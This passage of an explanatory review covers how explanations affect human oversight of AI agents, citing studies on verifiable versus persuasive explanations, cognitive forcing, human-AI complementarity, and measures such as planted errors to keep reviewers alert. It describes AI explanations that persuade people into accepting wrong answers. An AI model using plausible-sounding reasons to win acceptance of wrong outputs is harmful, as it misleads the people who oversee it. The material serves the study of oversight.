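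To support a claim that one option is best, an explanation needs to cover the alternatives. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the route to one exit won't help people check that the exit is the nearest, but drawing the shortest route to every exit will. By the same reasoning, a robot that claims the service lift is fastest should also show how long the other routes would take.

Many of the explanations researchers have tested highlight the words or features that most influenced the AI. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. If an AI classes the review as positive and highlights the praise, it gives a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Highlighting works much better when someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI marks the sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm, because the reader can then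 check the answer at a glance.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer. In the five cases where it did, people and the AI together outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, this happened only three times, and in those three it also happened without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

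They also argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than being able to check the answer. A valid path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit some other way. A complete list of a large model's weights would be faithful but useless for checking. Faithfulness matters more if the nurse will work with the same robot tomorrow and needs to predict what it will do.

An expert can often check parts of an agent's plan even when there is no single right plan. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two agents direct simulated air traffic. Hawk followed rules, while Falcon optimised the plans of several aircraft together. When an aircraft was selected, the screen circled the others that the agent treated as limiting what the selected aircraft could safely do.

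The controllers compared these circles with their own view of the traffic. They thought Hawk gave too much weight to the risk of one aircraft catching up with another, because their speeds differed by only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". The circles let the controllers point to a specific error, which a general claim that Hawk was keeping aircraft apart would not have done. Falcon's complete plans also gave the controllers more to check, but were harder for them to interpret.

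The controllers trusted the agents less when the agents repeatedly fell short of professional standards, even if their behaviour was safe. These findings are preliminary and come from comments that controllers made while watching. Procter and colleagues did not measure whether the controllers' trust matched the agents' reliability or whether the displays would improve the controllers' work.

### Reasons that persuade

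People can also find a reason convincing without checking it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with an AI about as accurate as their participants. Many earlier studies, such as Lai and Tan's deception experiment, used AIs much more accurate than people. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer law-school admission questions, leaving about 100 usable participants for each version of each task.

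On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

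For the law questions, the researchers prepared arguments in a similar style for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, so readers couldn't tell which was right from the quality of the writing. On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy to judge themselves, which may have made them less willing to believe it.

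Whether persuasion improves the overall result depends on who is right more often:

change in accuracy = share of answers switched × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy on those cases)

An explanation can change people's accuracy without making them better or worse at telling good advice from bad. Suppose it makes them switch to the AI's answer in 10% of cases. If the AI is right in 80% of those cases and they would have been right in 60%, their accuracy rises by two percentage points. If the two figures are swapped, it falls by two.

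Bansal and colleagues had the AI also argue for its second choice when it was unsure, to make it less persuasive. People then agreed with it less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. People can doubt a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis also suggests that persuasion was not the main problem in the law task.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia matches in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with LLM agents. On some questions, each team answered first and then saw two agents' answers, confidence and explanations. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But people trusted features such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was correct.

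When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer, the players failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. An agent's explanation can therefore reinforce a mistake a person has already made, as well as introduce a new one.

### Making people think first

Researchers have tried to counter persuasion with cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a decision before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Depending on the version, participants had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or click a button to see it.

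The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. These are the results for that part of the task:

| | No AI | Ordinary AI explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
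| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people without an AI. Their overall results did not improve significantly either. The 19-point gain on the questions the AI got wrong, a quarter of the total, should have raised the overall score by almost five points, but it rose by only one. People must therefore have lost most of the benefit by getting more answers wrong when the AI was right.

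Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that the most effective designs were the least popular, but on average people rated the forcing designs significantly worse only for complexity, not for trust or preference. People who trusted or liked the system more did tend to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got significantly better at choosing the whole replacement correctly, while the rest did not. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient.

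The waiting time would add up with an agent that often asks for approval. If it asked the nurse 40 times a day and made her wait 30 seconds each time, she would spend 20 minutes a day waiting, and she might not use that time to think about the requests.

Telling people about a system's limits beforehand takes less time. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people each received one of five introductions, then saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. One introduction warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

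Only that warning, not the examples of confident and uncertain predictions, reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. The effect was modest, since the set of cases people saw accounted for substantially more of the variation than the introduction did. People's calibration did not steadily improve over the 15 cases, perhaps because they never learned the correct diagnoses.

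### What the person can add

According to the complementarity account, a person and an agent can do better together than either could alone only if each can correct some of the other's mistakes. If the agent performs better than the person, the person must have knowledge the agent lacks and recognise when to use it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

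The result depended heavily on who was stronger. Pairings beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), and fell short when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
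| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the effect is probably also arithmetic, because a stronger AI makes fewer mistakes for people to correct and gives more right answers that they could wrongly override.

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In newer studies of generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that the gains from working with AI over working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). As in the 2024 analysis, people with AI did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53, across 420 papers). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI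 (g = −0.35).

This could mean that newer explanations are more useful, or that they persuade people to follow an AI that performs better than people do, since the gains over people working alone were larger when the AI was the stronger performer. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors tested. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by people.

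A 2026 study of AI oversight measured how much human help improved an AI's accuracy. The 1,886 test items covered factual knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of them. Sending items to people based on the AI's confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%.

People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the items, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it could have raised accuracy to 77.8%. Using the confidence scores to choose achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain, because the AI's scores were about as high when it was wrong as when it was right. When the AI's confidence was low, showing people its two best answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. This improvement came mainly from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions rather than catching its errors.

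Even perfectly calibrated trust may bring little benefit if the AI is rarely right. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly, but whose explanations always let people tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the correct answers and classify the rest herself, reaching 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. Someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

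Conditions were more favourable in the trivia matches, where the question writers deliberately made the questions hard for people and agents in different ways. Teams of both did better than either alone, and found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the players nor the agents had it at first. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI divided the work, even compared with the better of the two (p = 0.031). Giving the nurse the parts of a task that depend on knowing the ward may therefore help more than asking her to review everything.

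### When experts gain from explanations

Explanations have also improved experts' work in realistic tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), factory workers at Siemens each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI's score for each picture, and some also saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the score.

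| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

People's balanced accuracy rose significantly in both experiments, and they took no longer to decide. Balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on pictures with a defect or lesion and their accuracy on pictures without one.

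The factory workers became better at recognising both the AI's right predictions and its wrong ones. This fits the verifiability account, because the heatmap showed them where to look and they could compare the product with a picture of a faultless one. The radiologists accepted more right predictions but also overruled fewer wrong ones, which fits the persuasion account. Their accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right.

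Expertise alone can't explain the difference, since both groups knew their work well. They improved to only slightly above the AI's own balanced accuracy of 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% for the X-rays.

A trace could help the nurse, as the heatmap helped the factory workers, if it linked directly to the supplier's page showing the glove size. She could then compare that size with the one on the ward's list instead of judging whether the agent's reason for its choice sounded sensible.

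### Supporting people who oversee agents

Better explanations may not be enough if people gradually lose the skills they need to use them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents for long periods weakens the attention and judgement that oversight requires. It draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice at handling failures as machines become more capable.

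Mitchell and colleagues compiled an inventory of ways to support oversight, in six groups. The last column shows how each might affect the nurse's checks:

| Approach | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record her own view before seeing the agent's | Makes a plausible reason less persuasive |
| Decision design | Review related actions together, after automatic checks | Reduces the time that checking takes |
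| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors to see whether she catches them | Shows how many errors she misses |
| Training | Regularly do the task without AI | Preserves knowledge the agent may lack |
| Workload | Take breaks and rotate between tasks | Keeps her alert enough to notice errors |
| Role design | Reward careful review instead of speed | Makes checking more worthwhile |

Planted errors could also give the nurse a reason to keep checking a reliable agent. If 2% of its orders contain real mistakes and her manager plants errors in another 8%, she again has a 10% chance of finding something wrong. Checking is worth three minutes of her time if missing a planted error is as bad for her as missing a real one. But someone has to create and remove the planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. Staff may learn to catch planted errors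 without supervising the agent any better.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test the inventory, and some of its measures are new proposals. They agree that better explanations and tools are part of the solution, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase trust when it isn't warranted, and depend on the same mental abilities that using agents may weaken.

The maze and factory experiments suggest that some explanations take much less effort to use than others. But how much even a very clear explanation helps depends on what the person already knows. For example, a link to the supplier's page lets the nurse check the order in seconds only if she knows which gloves the ward needs.
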